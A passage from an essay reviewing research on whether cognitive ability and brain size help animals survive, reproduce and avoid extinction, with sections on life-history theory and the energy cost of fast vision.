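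Rochais and her colleagues suggest that bold mice may have done better on the lid test because they were willing to look for food in a strange place, and that they took similar risks outside. If so, the test partly measured willingness to take risks. The escape box was closer to the mice's everyday need to reach shelter, although its door made the task less natural.

Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, ran a similar study on gray mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates in Madagascar. They caught 198 lemurs, kept each for no more than three nights at a time, and tested problem-solving, spatial memory, self-control and whether they could pull in food attached to a cable tie. They also measured how much each lemur explored an unfamiliar arena. They counted a lemur as dead if they hadn't recaptured it within 161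 days. This is reasonable because the lemurs readily enter baited traps, and many had done so more than 100 times.

The researchers averaged the test results into one score for each of the 147 lemurs that took at least three of the cognitive tests. Lemurs with better scores lived longer after testing. The model's coefficient implies that a lemur whose score was one standard deviation worse than another's had about a 36% higher risk of dying at any given time, if the two were alike in sex, weight, age and the other traits measured. Being one standard deviation heavier had a benefit of similar size. No single test clearly predicted survival, although problem-solving and self-control came close.

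More exploratory lemurs did worse on the cognitive tests, but they lived longer than less exploratory lemurs with the same scores. The researchers suggest a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Some lemurs may survive by gathering information carefully, while others cover more ground and make more mistakes. If the two strategies work about equally well, selection could maintain both.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which researchers attribute to a general factor, or general intelligence. The lemurs' scores on different tests did not go together in this way, and neither did the striped mice's, so the lemurs' averaged score may not measure general intelligence. An average of unrelated skills can still predict survival if several of them help a little. Averaging also reduces the effect of luck on any one test. That effect was considerable here, because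 when 20 lemurs repeated the problem-solving test, their two scores hardly agreed. In the mice, however, a combined score did not predict survival.

Results on general ability are equally mixed in birds. Fichtel and colleagues recount that Australian magpies that did well on one test tended to do well on others, and females with higher general scores reproduced more successfully. In spotted bowerbirds and Arabian babblers, general scores did not predict reproductive success.

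### When slow learners do better

One of the negative cases came from Madden's own earlier research. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, raised pheasant chicks in captivity to give them all the same upbringing, then tested them before releasing them on a farm in Devon. Each chick learned a rule for finding a mealworm, based on the food's position in 2014 and the colour around it in 2015, and then had to learn the opposite rule. Of 154 birds, 76 were still alive 60 days after release, at about four months old.

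The survivors had been about 30% slower to reverse what they had learned. Birds that were faster at the initial learning were more likely to survive if they were heavy, but less likely if they were light. When the researchers analysed the two years separately, the effect of reversal speed was similar in both but significant only in 2014. They measured speed as the improvement between a bird's first 15 choices and its last 15, so a bird that made few mistakes at the start had less room to improve and could look slow.

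In *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, Evans, Smith and Raine (2017) tested how quickly 85 bumblebee workers from five colonies learned to associate a colour with food. They fitted the bees with electronic tags and let them forage outdoors in Egham, near London. Forty-nine of the bees foraged regularly, making 4,619 trips between them. For about a tenth of the trips, observers recorded the pollen and nectar the bees brought back.

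Fast- and slow-learning bumblebees collected food at similar rates and made a similar number of trips a day, but the fast learners foraged on fewer days. The researchers concluded that slow learners brought more food home over their lives. This matters for fitness because colonies that collect more food produce more new queens and males. However, the lifetime totals are estimates from a sample of trips, and the researchers inferred that bees that stopped coming back had died.

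Better learning may have shortened the bumblebees' lives because nervous tissue uses so much energy. In a laboratory experiment that Evans and her colleagues cite, honeybees that learned well died sooner when deprived of food, much as the larvae of Mery's good learners did worse when food was short. That would fit the bumblebee result, but nobody measured how much energy the bumblebees used. The explanation works less well for the pheasants, because the quick reversers weighed no less than other birds at release and the researchers found no birds that had starved.

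A test score may also reflect personality, as it perhaps did in the lid-opening mice. Pheasants that reversed quickly were more exploratory as chicks, and a bird that wanders away from its release pen meets more foxes. But exploration did not predict survival, and the birds that reversed quickly did not visit more feeding stations. The researchers therefore doubt that personality explains the whole result.

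They also consider whether flexibility was a bad strategy on that farm. The feeders always contained grain, so a bird that found one and kept returning to it would be well fed, could learn where to hide nearby and would meet fewer predators than one that kept trying new places. As with the earlier condition for learning, there is little to gain from being ready to change a choice that keeps being right. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and it may apply only to managed land with reliable food.

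The surroundings may also explain why fast-learning bees gained so little. If rewarding flowers are plentiful, a bee can collect food quickly without being choosy. In an earlier study by Raine and Chittka, slow-learning colonies in a city brought back 40% less nectar than fast-learning ones. Food may have been harder to find there, but the two studies also differed in method. Raine and Chittka tested some workers from each colony and measured the foraging of others, whereas Evans and her colleagues followed the same bees throughout.

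Another possibility, which seems unlikely for bumblebees, is that fast learners get stuck in their habits and adapt badly when flowers change. *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees* tested this idea in several colonies and found no such trade-off. Evans and her colleagues cite evidence that fast learners are also quicker to reverse an association.

Worse cognitive performance sometimes brings a benefit. Male prairie voles with signs of poor spatial memory get lost and wander, so they meet more females and father more young. Female great tits that are worse at solving problems lay fewer eggs but are less likely to abandon their nests. Researchers may be missing other cases because they tend to label slow learning "poor" from the start and then look only for its disadvantages.

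### Testing what reproduction depends on

The weak results for reproduction have led some researchers to question the tests. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, argues that there is still no compelling evidence that better cognitive performance leads to greater reproductive success. Many studies use tasks from laboratory psychology, such as opening a box to get food. An animal can often do this through persistence or strength, and it may never face a similar problem in the wild. Body size and physical condition also affect breeding so strongly that any effect of cognition is hard to detect.

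She recommends starting with a behaviour that reproduction plainly depends on, then asking what the animal has to learn to do it well. Her main example is nest building. A bird that makes a mistake while feeding can usually correct it within minutes. But if its eggs fail because the nest was too cold, it may have to wait a year for another chance, so it should benefit from learning what went wrong.

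Experiments on zebra finches suggest that some birds learn from breeding. In one experiment, pairs built their first nest in a room at either 14°C or 30°C. Birds in the cooler room used more material, and birds that used more material were more likely to produce live young. The researchers then moved some pairs to the other temperature and let all the pairs build again. Pairs that had succeeded used about the same amount as before, whatever the new temperature, while those that had failed added more.

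In another experiment, researchers gave some finches nest material in a colour they disliked. Those that raised young in these nests came to prefer that colour. The birds evidently linked the material to their success, even though its colour presumably had no effect. Learning from a single breeding attempt can therefore mislead a bird as well as help it.

Wild bird species differ in how they respond to past nesting success or failure. Blue tits that succeed tend to add insulation in much the same way the next year, while those that fail vary what they do, and some improve their chances by adding it earlier. Mountain chickadees do not seem to change the size of their nests after either outcome. Their memory for food is clearly valuable, but they apparently don't apply experience to everything.

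With Healy's approach, researchers would need fewer inferences to connect a test result to fitness. They could measure how well each bird adjusts its second nest and count the young that result. So far, the nest studies show that some birds learn from breeding, but not that the best learners leave the most offspring over a lifetime.

### Humans

Fichtel and colleagues cite two human studies whose findings are consistent with their lemur results. In a Chinese population, people with better cognitive function had a lower risk of dying, independently of body mass index. Swedish men with higher intelligence scores had more children.

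Neither result shows how selection acted on human intelligence in the past. The Swedish finding covers only men, and the number of children people have today depends on contraception, careers and the cost of raising a family. The link could have been absent or reversed when large human brains were evolving.

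## Do large-brained species last longer?

A trait that helps individuals can still shorten the life of their species, as heavy male investment apparently did in ostracods. Biologists therefore have to compare species, usually by relative brain size, to find out whether intelligence affects how long a lineage lasts. Harvard University's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) gives the example of some cockatoos that weigh about a pound, much the same as a spruce grouse, but have brains three to four times as large.

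According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the cockatoo should cope better when conditions change. A large brain helps an animal invent new behaviour, such as eating something else when its usual food runs out, and this protects it from dangers that would kill a less flexible animal. If that is right, large-brained species should have lower death rates and do better in unfamiliar places.

Both predictions have support in birds. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) draws on records of adult deaths in wild populations and reports that species with larger brains for their body size had lower mortality.

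People have also released birds outside their native ranges hundreds of times, which gives biologists something close to an experiment. *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment*, by Sol, Duncan and colleagues, used records of 645 introductions of 195 species. Species with larger relative brains were more likely to establish themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how much effort people put into introducing them. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* used a measure closer to intelligence, a species' tendency to invent new behaviour. Among 247 introduced species, the more innovative ones established themselves more often.

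Amphibians and reptiles follow the same pattern in most of the world. But *Smart Moves*, a study of species that people had moved to new regions, found that smaller-brained species did better in Australasia. It suggests this is because food is scarcer there, so an animal gains more by saving energy than by being flexible. Similarly, the larvae of Mery's good learners did worse only when food was short.

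*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success*, a study of parrots in the United States, found no link between relative brain size and success. Only the time since a species first arrived made a clear difference. The paper describes its model as cursory, and parrots may be a poor test because most have large brains.

It is also hard to tell which came first, the large brain or the difficult environment. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared more than 1,200 species and found larger brains in those with more variable surroundings. These birds may have evolved larger brains after moving into seasonal regions, or only birds that already had large brains may have been able to move there.

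### Large brains and slow breeding

None of these studies measured how long a species lasts. An introduced bird that breeds successfully in a new country has survived there for decades at most. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) looked at extinction risk more directly and found that larger brains indirectly put mammals at greater risk.

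The researchers scored 474 living mammal species from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered) using the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List, which ranks species by extinction risk. They then used path analysis, which separates direct effects from indirect ones. In this method, researchers draw a diagram with arrows showing which traits affect which, then work out what the data should look like if the diagram is correct. For example, if brain size affects extinction risk only by lengthening pregnancy and delaying weaning, species with the same pregnancy length and weaning age should face the same risk on average, whatever their brain size.

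Gonzalez-Voyer and his colleagues compared 36 diagrams. The best-fitting ones had arrows from both brain size and body size to breeding and population density, and those without an arrow from brain size to breeding fitted very badly. Mammals with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were linked to higher extinction risk. The paper's abstract also lists smaller litters as a reason for the higher risk, but the main analysis connected large brains to extinction risk only through pregnancy and weaning.

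Once the researchers had accounted for slower breeding and lower population density, brain size made no further difference to extinction risk. Any protection these mammals gained from flexible behaviour was too small to detect. Primates were an exception, as those with larger brains were at greater risk even after these adjustments.

The kind of threat may matter. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, long pregnancies and late weaning were again linked to higher risk, probably because slow breeders take longer to replace the animals they lose. The 40 species threatened by habitat loss without hunting showed no such link, but only 11 of them were in serious danger, too few to tell whether a link exists.

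The sample covers about a tenth of all mammal species and includes relatively few rodents and bats. The result may not apply to birds. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no higher extinction risk in large-brained birds. They suggest that in species whose chicks hatch helpless, the mother has help raising them, so a larger brain need not mean fewer young.

### How both results can hold

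Sol studied birds and Gonzalez-Voyer studied mammals, but both results could hold for a single species. Sol measured how likely an adult is to die, whereas extinction depends on whether births in a population keep up with deaths. Animals with large brains may avoid more dangers while their population still recovers slowly from losses.

The following invented example compares two species under good conditions, then adds hunting. As before, lifetime offspring are births divided by deaths, and growth is births minus deaths.

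| | Small-brained species | Large-brained species |
|---|---|---|
| Births per individual per year | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Deaths per individual per year | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Average lifespan in years | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Average offspring per lifetime | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Growth rate without hunting | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Growth rate if hunting adds 0.12 deaths | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Without hunting, the large-brained animals live more than twice as long as the small-brained ones and leave slightly more offspring. A biologist comparing death rates would conclude that their brains protect them. Suppose hunting then adds 0.12 deaths per individual each year in both species. Births still exceed deaths in the small-brained species, but the large-brained species shrinks by about 2% a year and halves in about 35 years, even though its members still live longer.

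This assumes that a large brain is no help against hunters. If the large-brained animals learned to avoid more than a sixth of the extra deaths, their population would grow again. So whether a large brain helps a species persist depends on whether it prevents enough deaths from the particular threat to make up for slower breeding.

Each part of this account has some evidence behind it. The large-brained guppies described earlier had 19% fewer offspring, which Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite as the only experimental evidence they knew of that larger brains reduce the number of offspring. In primates, *Slowly but Surely* found that species with larger brains start breeding later, but more of their young survive to that age. Brain size affected the survival of the young about twice as strongly as body size did. Better survival can offset the effect of late breeding on an individual's lifetime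 number of offspring, but the population's maximum growth rate remains lower.

*Slowly but Surely* also cites evidence that populations of large-brained primates and birds are more stable. This could help them persist, since a population that seldom crashes has less need to recover quickly. The benefit would disappear if a new threat kept killing animals faster than they could breed, and parrots may now face such a threat. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* found that parrots with larger brains live longer, as the buffer hypothesis predicts, but notes that long-lived species are also more likely to be threatened.

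### Counting species that have already died out

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues left out species that were already extinct. Studies that include them often find the opposite link between brain size and extinction.

Many large mammals disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, as the climate changed and humans spread across the world. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 50 of the lost species with 291 living ones, estimating brain size from the volume of the skull cavity. For a given body size, the living species had brains 83% larger on average. The difference fell to 53% after accounting for each species' taxonomic order, and to 14% after accounting for the full family tree.

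The estimates differ so much because whole groups with small brains lost nearly all their largest members. Among the anteaters and their relatives in the sample, the largest extinct species, a ground sloth, weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the largest living one, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. Many of these groups lived in South America and Australia, where the animals had no experience of human hunters and the climate may have changed more severely. The 14% figure is therefore the safest estimate of how much brain size itself contributed. It still suggests that larger brains helped mammals survive, although body size mattered more.

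Eric Abelson found a similar advantage over a much longer period. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes his study of 224 species from 40 million to 12,000 years ago, all in the mammal order that includes dogs, cats and weasels. For most species, having a brain twice as large relative to body size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time, but it made little difference for the heaviest tenth.

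Abelson had earlier found the reverse in living mammals. *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* reports that species with larger brains for their body size are now at greater risk of extinction, especially if their bodies are small. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* also links larger brains to higher risk.

Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*, argue that such contradictions arise partly because the studies cover different periods. They examined 210 species weighing at least one kilogram, 11 of which had gone extinct worldwide in the past 130,000 years. Across all 210 species, those with smaller brains were more likely to have gone extinct. When the researchers excluded the extinct species, brain size made no clear difference to which of the others had survived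 in particular regions and forests.

Past extinctions may have removed the species least able to adapt. If the survivors can all avoid hunters reasonably well, further differences in flexibility may matter less than how quickly each species breeds. The threats may also have changed. Abelson suggests that even a very clever animal cannot overcome a badly polluted or degraded habitat. Both explanations could be true, and the studies do not show how much each contributes.

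The studies also measure different outcomes. Dembitzer and Abelson counted species that had gone extinct, while Red List studies estimate living species' risk of extinction. Conservation could save many of the large-brained species now at risk, and some small-brained species that look safe could disappear.

### Mass extinctions

Most of these extinctions happened gradually or affected mainly large animals. In a mass extinction, many kinds of organism die out within a geologically short time, and traits that normally help a species survive may no longer help. About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous, an asteroid impact and its aftermath wiped out about 76% of species, including every dinosaur except the birds.

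*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), a philosophical paper on the value of general intelligence, reviews research on which species survived. Survival was linked to small bodies, broad diets, flexible metabolisms and living in burrows or water. Mammals that did not live in trees also seem to have done better than those that did. Intelligence is not among the traits listed, and Klotz takes this as a sign that it did not help.

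But by Klotz's own account, the extinction studies he cites did not include cognitive complexity as a variable, so its absence from their results is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. He also notes that large predatory dinosaurs and marine reptiles died out despite complex behaviour or keen senses, but their body size could explain their extinction regardless of their brains. A fair test would compare related species with similar body sizes but different brain sizes, as Dembitzer and colleagues did for recent mammals.

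Klotz has better evidence in the timing of mammal brain growth. The mammals that survived the impact were small, mostly nocturnal insect-eaters with modest brains. He cites research showing that brain size increased afterwards, as their descendants spread into niches the dinosaurs had left vacant. The larger brains of later mammals therefore cannot explain why mammals survived. Among the mammals alive at the time, those with slightly larger brains may still have done better than the rest.

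By contrast, Torres and colleagues proposed in 2021 that changes in the brain may help explain why the ancestors of living birds survived when other dinosaurs did not. Living birds have larger, rounder brains than other reptiles, with an expanded cerebrum and cerebellum. *Whence the birds*, a review of bird evolution, notes that researchers have linked these features both to flight and to survival at the end of the Cretaceous.

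Few fossils are good enough to test this idea. Chiappe, Navalón and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fossil basicranium clarifies the origin of the avian central nervous system* that bird skulls from the age of dinosaurs are rarely preserved in three dimensions, so biologists know little about when the modern bird brain arose. Some dinosaurs with partly birdlike brains still died out. *Novel neuroanatomical integration and scaling define avian brain shape evolution and development* found that the cerebellum of troodontids, an extinct group of small dinosaurs closely related to birds, came close to the pattern in living birds.

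Even if the brain helped birds survive, intelligence may not have been the reason. A brain that controls flight or processes vision well could help a bird escape danger or find scattered food without making it a better learner. The ancestors of living birds also differed from other dinosaurs in many ways besides their brains, and with only one extinction to study, researchers have little chance of separating the effects.

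Klotz extends his argument to the other great extinctions, including the one about 252 million years ago that destroyed roughly 81% of marine species. Small generalists again did best, and he cites no direct comparison of brain sizes there either. He accepts that a species might one day be intelligent enough to foresee and prevent such a disaster. No species in the fossil record could have deflected an asteroid, so we cannot learn from past extinctions how much that ability would help a species survive.

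### The argument from persistence

Klotz argues more broadly that we judge intelligence by a biased standard. People usually measure a species' success by its technology or its control over the environment, which are what human intelligence produces. He proposes persistence as a more neutral measure because it applies equally to an ape and a bacterium.

He argues that unintelligent organisms have done far better by that measure. Cyanobacteria have existed for about 2.7 to 3.5 billion years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with little change in form, and sharks more than 400 million. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so horseshoe crabs have existed about 1,500 times as long. Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven and may even be negative, partly because he thinks it leads species that have it to endanger themselves.

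Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs means comparing the age of one species with that of a large group. Over 450 million years, that group has included many species that no longer exist. Humans also belong to an old group, the vertebrates, which have existed for hundreds of millions of years. To compare species instead, we would need to know how long each horseshoe crab species lasted before it died out or evolved into another.

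Even a comparison between species would be of little use yet, because *Homo sapiens* is still alive and we know only its age so far. If the extinction rates estimated for the ostracods described earlier stayed constant, a species of the most vulnerable kind would have about an 83% chance of lasting 300,000 years, and one of the most durable kind about a 98% chance. Either would probably last as long as we have, so our survival so far is almost no evidence of which kind we resemble.

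All living lineages are also equally old, because every organism alive today comes from an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the origin of life, which Klotz puts at 3.7 to 4 billion years ago. When the first horseshoe crabs appeared, our ancestors were alive too, although they looked nothing like us. The horseshoe crab's 450 million years measure how long its general form has stayed recognisable. Our lineage has lasted just as long while changing much more, and biologists gave its later members new names. Nearly all of that time passed before human-level intelligence existed, so such intelligence doesn't explain how long our lineage has lasted.

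Finally, the ancient groups on Klotz's list are there because they survived. Trilobites and ammonites also lacked general intelligence, and they are extinct. Suppose 1,000 unintelligent groups and one intelligent group each have a 1% chance of lasting 450 million years. We would expect about ten of the unintelligent groups to last that long, while the intelligent one would have a 99% chance of dying out sooner. Someone who looked only at the survivors would probably see about ten unintelligent groups and no intelligent one, even though intelligence made no difference to the odds.

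Klotz acknowledges this survivorship bias and replies that some unintelligent lineages have persisted for an extraordinarily long time, whereas no generally intelligent one has. That is true, but humans appeared only 300,000 years ago and have not had the opportunity to last that long. Klotz also says that human extinction within the next few thousand years would count as a clear negative result. It would be strong evidence that intelligence does not guarantee survival, but we could not infer from one extinction how intelligent species usually fare.

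Klotz cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues as direct evidence that intelligence may harm a lineage. They studied brain size in living mammals, at a time when humans are hunting many of them and destroying their habitats. Evidence from Abelson's fossil carnivores and from the mammals that survived the late Quaternary suggests that larger brains were often an advantage under other conditions.

Klotz is right that organisms do not need general intelligence to persist for hundreds of millions of years, and that humans have not existed long enough to show whether it helps. But we cannot infer from the ages of horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria whether greater intelligence would lengthen or shorten a species' existence. The studies that include both extinct and living species are better suited to that question, but they compare ordinary differences in brain size among mammals. They include no other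 species with human-level intelligence whose fate we could compare with ours.

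## Slow-developing mammals and the price of speed

Large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction partly because they breed slowly, and it is not obvious why slow breeding evolves at all. An elephant that had her first calf at six instead of eleven would seem to have a reproductive advantage over the rest of her herd. If her daughters inherited the trait, early breeding should have become common long ago.

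### How generation time affects growth

Let R be the lifetime number of surviving offspring per parent. In animals with two sexes, biologists usually count daughters per mother, so that they don't count each calf twice. If T is the generation time in years, the population multiplies by R every T years. Its yearly growth rate is therefore roughly

r = ln(R)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take two invented species, both with R = 2. The one with a half-year generation grows at a rate of about 1.39 a year, and the one with a 25-year generation at about 0.028. In ten years the first multiplies about a million times, while the second grows by about a third. The slow species could not make up the difference by having larger families. To match the fast one, each mother would need about a thousand trillion surviving daughters.

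If R = 1, however, both species have a growth rate of zero, whatever their T, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Short generations speed up decline as well as growth. If R falls to 0.9, the fast species loses half its members in just over three years, and the slow one in more than 160.

The formula is approximate because mothers have daughters at different ages. The exact rate comes from the Euler–Lotka equation, which adds up the daughters a female can expect at each age but gives less weight to later ones if the population is growing. An early daughter counts for more because she makes up a larger share of the population while it is still small, and she starts breeding sooner.

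### Empty and full habitats

Breeding early therefore helps most when a population has room to grow. In the following invented example, one variant of a species breeds later than the other, spends longer growing, and ends up with slightly more surviving daughters.

| | Early breeders | Late breeders |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time in years | 20 | 25 |
| Daughters per mother in an empty habitat | 1.60 | 1.70 |
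| Yearly growth in an empty habitat | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Daughters per mother if crowding kills 40% of the young | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Yearly growth if crowding kills 40% of the young | −0.20% | 0.08% |
| Yearly growth if crowding adds 2.2% to everyone's death rate | 0.15% | −0.08% |

In the empty habitat, the early breeders spread even though each has fewer daughters. Once crowding kills 40% of the young, the late breeders spread instead, because growth is close to zero and a shorter generation no longer makes up for fewer daughters. But if crowding kills adults and young at the same rate, both growth rates fall by the same amount and the early breeders stay ahead. Whether a full habitat favours slow breeding therefore depends on how crowding limits growth.

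In *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, Baldini (2015) shows that anthropologists' common assumption that selection maximises R is correct only under a strict set of conditions. He reanalysed an influential model of how humans evolved to live long and mature late, and found that its conclusions no longer held when he made simple changes to the way crowding limited the population.

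Biologists used to summarise the contrast between empty and full habitats as *r*-selection and *K*-selection, terms from work by Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson. The letters refer to the logistic equation, in which a population of N individuals grows by rN(1 − N/K) a year and K is the number the habitat can support. Selection favours fast reproduction when the population is well below K and growing at nearly its full rate r, but favours individuals that cope well with crowding when the population is near K.

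Eric Pianka later listed traits for each type. According to *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, *r*-selected species were supposed to be small, to mature early and to have many offspring, and *K*-selected species the reverse. This suggested that biologists could arrange all species along a single line from fast to slow.

*Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* argues that Pianka identified the *r*-selected traits correctly but was wrong to assign their opposites to *K*-selected species. Small size and early breeding can also evolve in a stable population if mortality is high and crowding reduces fertility or the survival of the young. Suppose half of all adults die each year whatever they do. An animal that delays breeding for two years then has a 25% chance of surviving to breed. If 2% die each year, the chance is 96%, and even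 a modest benefit from growing larger first could justify the delay.

Crowding can also affect each stage of life differently. *Contrasting patterns of density‐dependent selection at different life stages* argues that this can produce more than one fast–slow axis, so a species may be slow in one respect and fast in another. Sturgeon, for example, take many years to mature but then lay enormous numbers of eggs. Modern life-history theorists still consider how full the habitat is, as MacArthur and Wilson did, but they also consider which ages die and how crowding affects each age.

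### Elephants, apes and whales

Few predators can kill a healthy adult elephant, so elephants can start breeding late. In Samburu, in northern Kenya, females had their first calf at 11.3 years on average, according to *Comparative Demography of an At-Risk African Elephant Population*. *Demographic Variables for Wild Asian Elephants Using Longitudinal Observations* gives an average of 13.4 years for 21 wild Asian elephants and assumes that pregnancy lasts 22 months.

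*Identifying the Effects of Social Disruption through Translocation on African Elephants* reports that African elephants have a calf every 3.5 to 4.5 years. For Asian elephants, *Reproductive cessation and post-reproductive lifespan in Asian elephants and pre-industrial humans* found an average of six years between calves, across 1,480 intervals. Mothers over 40 had the shortest gaps, at 4.7 years, so a female that survives to that age still has a good deal of breeding ahead of her.

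Apes and whales are similarly slow. The figures below are rounded and vary between populations.

| | Starts breeding at | Years between births | Can live to |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 11 | 4 | 70 |
| Chimpanzee | 13–14 | 5–6 | over 50 |
| Orangutan | 15 | 7–8 | over 50 |
| Sperm whale | 10 | 5 | over 70 |
| Bowhead whale | 25 | 3–4 | over 200 |

The elephant lifespan figure comes from Amboseli in southern Kenya, where researchers have followed known individuals since 1972. *The reproductive advantages of a long life* analyses 42 years of these observations and estimates that they cover only about 60% of a potential lifespan. It also cites evidence of a trade-off in working Asian elephants: females that start breeding early have more calves at a given age but die younger. This may partly explain why early breeding has not become the norm.

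Elephants may also breed sooner when they have fewer competitors. Females in Samburu had their first calves earlier than those in Amboseli and in two crowded populations from previous studies. Their average age at first calving was close to that in Kruger, where managers had culled elephants, and in Tarangire, where numbers were recovering. Food and rainfall also differ between these places, so density may not be the only cause.

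### Slow is not the same as unintelligent

People sometimes use elephants and whales as proof that evolution doesn't reward the most capable animals. They are good evidence against a general advantage of fast reproduction, but they are poor evidence against an advantage of intelligence, because many of the slowest mammals have large brains. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms and a sperm whale's about 8, and apes have large brains even for their body size. (The bowhead is different, since its brain is small for such an enormous body.)

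A slow life may make intelligence more useful. A large brain takes time to grow, and what an animal learns at ten is worth more if it can use the knowledge for another fifty years. The primates described earlier, whose young survived better in larger-brained species, fit this idea. Intelligence could also lead to a slow life, by keeping adults alive and so making it safe to breed late. Slow breeding and intelligence often go together, so the success of one is not evidence against the benefits of the other.

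Sloths are slow and have small brains, yet they are common in some Central and South American forests. They live mainly on leaves, which provide little energy and take days to digest. Three-toed sloths have one of the lowest metabolic rates of any mammal. Moving slowly saves energy and makes sloths harder for eagles to notice. Sloths are common in these forests because leaves are plentiful all year and few other mammals can live on so little energy.

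The sloth's slow way of life depends heavily on the forest. A sloth cannot outrun predators on the ground, and it would struggle in a cold climate because it generates so little heat. Its relatives, the giant ground sloths, all died out. A slow body with a small brain can work very well in one set of conditions, but we cannot tell from living sloths how well it would work elsewhere.

### Recovering from losses

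Slow breeders are most vulnerable when something new starts killing adults, as in the earlier hunting example. By the Samburu study's calculations, each female left 1.59 daughters and the generation time was 24.1 years. The formula above gives such a population a growth rate of about 1.9% a year. If poachers killed half of it and then stopped, it would need about 36 years to recover, and after a loss of 90% it would need about 120. The invented species with a half-year generation would recover from the same losses in six months and about 20 months. If poachers killed just an extra 2% of the elephants each year, across all ages, the population would stop growing.

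Elephants can breed a little faster after losses. The study of translocated elephants found shorter gaps between births in a herd of orphans than in another herd. In both herds, some females gave birth at only seven years old. But a mother still carries each calf for almost two years and normally has one at a time, which limits how much faster she can breed.

Whaling shows what can happen when hunters exceed that limit. Whalers killed more than 99% of Antarctic blue whales, and after decades of protection the population is still a small fraction of its former size. Humpback whales, which can breed somewhat faster, have recovered much better in several oceans. The life history of large whales worked well as long as adults seldom died young, and nothing in their past would have favoured the ability to recover from industrial whaling.

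### How quickly animals see

An animal that breeds slowly may still react quickly, so processing speed is a separate question. Researchers can compare species by showing animals a flickering light and increasing the flicker rate until the light looks steady to them. They call this rate the critical flicker fusion frequency, and an animal with a higher one can see faster changes.

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, gathered these measurements for 34 vertebrate species. (This is Kevin Healy, not the Healy who studies nest building.) Some came from animals trained to respond to flicker, and others from electrical recordings of the retina. A golden-mantled ground squirrel could distinguish up to 120 flashes a second, a pigeon 100, a dog 80, a human 60, a cat 55 and a leatherback turtle 15.

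Light level, metabolic rate and body weight together accounted for about 79% of the variation. Species that are active in dim light scored about 41 flashes a second lower than those active in bright light, because an eye has to collect light for longer when it is dim. Scores rose by about 13 flashes a second for each tenfold increase in metabolic rate per gram of body weight, and fell by about 2 for every extra 10 kilograms of body weight.

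The effect of size makes sense if fast vision is useful only to an animal that can act on it. Large animals take longer to change direction, so seeing a movement a few milliseconds earlier helps them less. Some species that particularly need fast vision use extra energy to get it. Swordfish, for example, warm their eyes, which lets them follow fast-moving prey. One species of tiger beetle runs too fast for its eyes to track its prey, so it has to keep stopping to find it again.

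These results also show that processing speed is distinct from intelligence. In Healy and his colleagues' data, a human brain weighs 1,300 grams and a ground squirrel's 3.6 grams, yet the squirrel can see flicker at twice the rate a human can. Adding brain mass to the analysis for the 28 species with available data did not change the effects of body size, metabolism and light.

The measurements came from many laboratories, some of which used light too dim to find an animal's true maximum. According to *Temporal vision*, a later review, much of the published flicker data lacks proper records of light level or temperature. The review finds some support in the 2013 result for the link with size and metabolism, but suggests that comparing closely related species would be more informative. A flicker test also measures only how fast an animal sees, which is the first step in deciding what to do.

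### Why fast cells are expensive

A fast eye uses a lot of energy. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) compared the light-sensing cells of four species of fly. The researchers put fine electrodes into cells in living retinas, shone a randomly flickering light on them and measured how much information each cell passed on. They estimated each cell's energy use from the flow of charged particles across its membrane, because the cell uses energy to pump those particles back.

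In bright light, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits a second. Those of the flesh fly, a larger and more active insect, carried about 1,000. The flesh fly's cells therefore carried about five times as much information, but they used about 25 times as much energy.

A light-sensing cell has to let more charge flow across its membrane to signal faster, and it needs more of the tiny structures that catch light to signal more precisely. Both make the cell use more energy even when idle. In darkness the cells still used about a fifth of the energy they used in full daylight, and in blowflies this idle use was about 2% of the insect's resting metabolism. When a flesh fly's cell carried information at the same low rate as a fruit fly's, it used about ten times as much energy per bit.

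A fly with a high-performance eye therefore uses extra energy even when it doesn't need that performance. The earlier model of the best amount of capacity assumed that every unit added the same burden, but in fly eyes each increase in performance takes more energy than the last. The researchers estimated that energy use rises with performance to the power of 1.7, so doubling performance would take about 3.2 times the energy. They call this estimate preliminary because it is based on only four species, but it helps explain why slow-flying crane flies have slow light-sensing cells.

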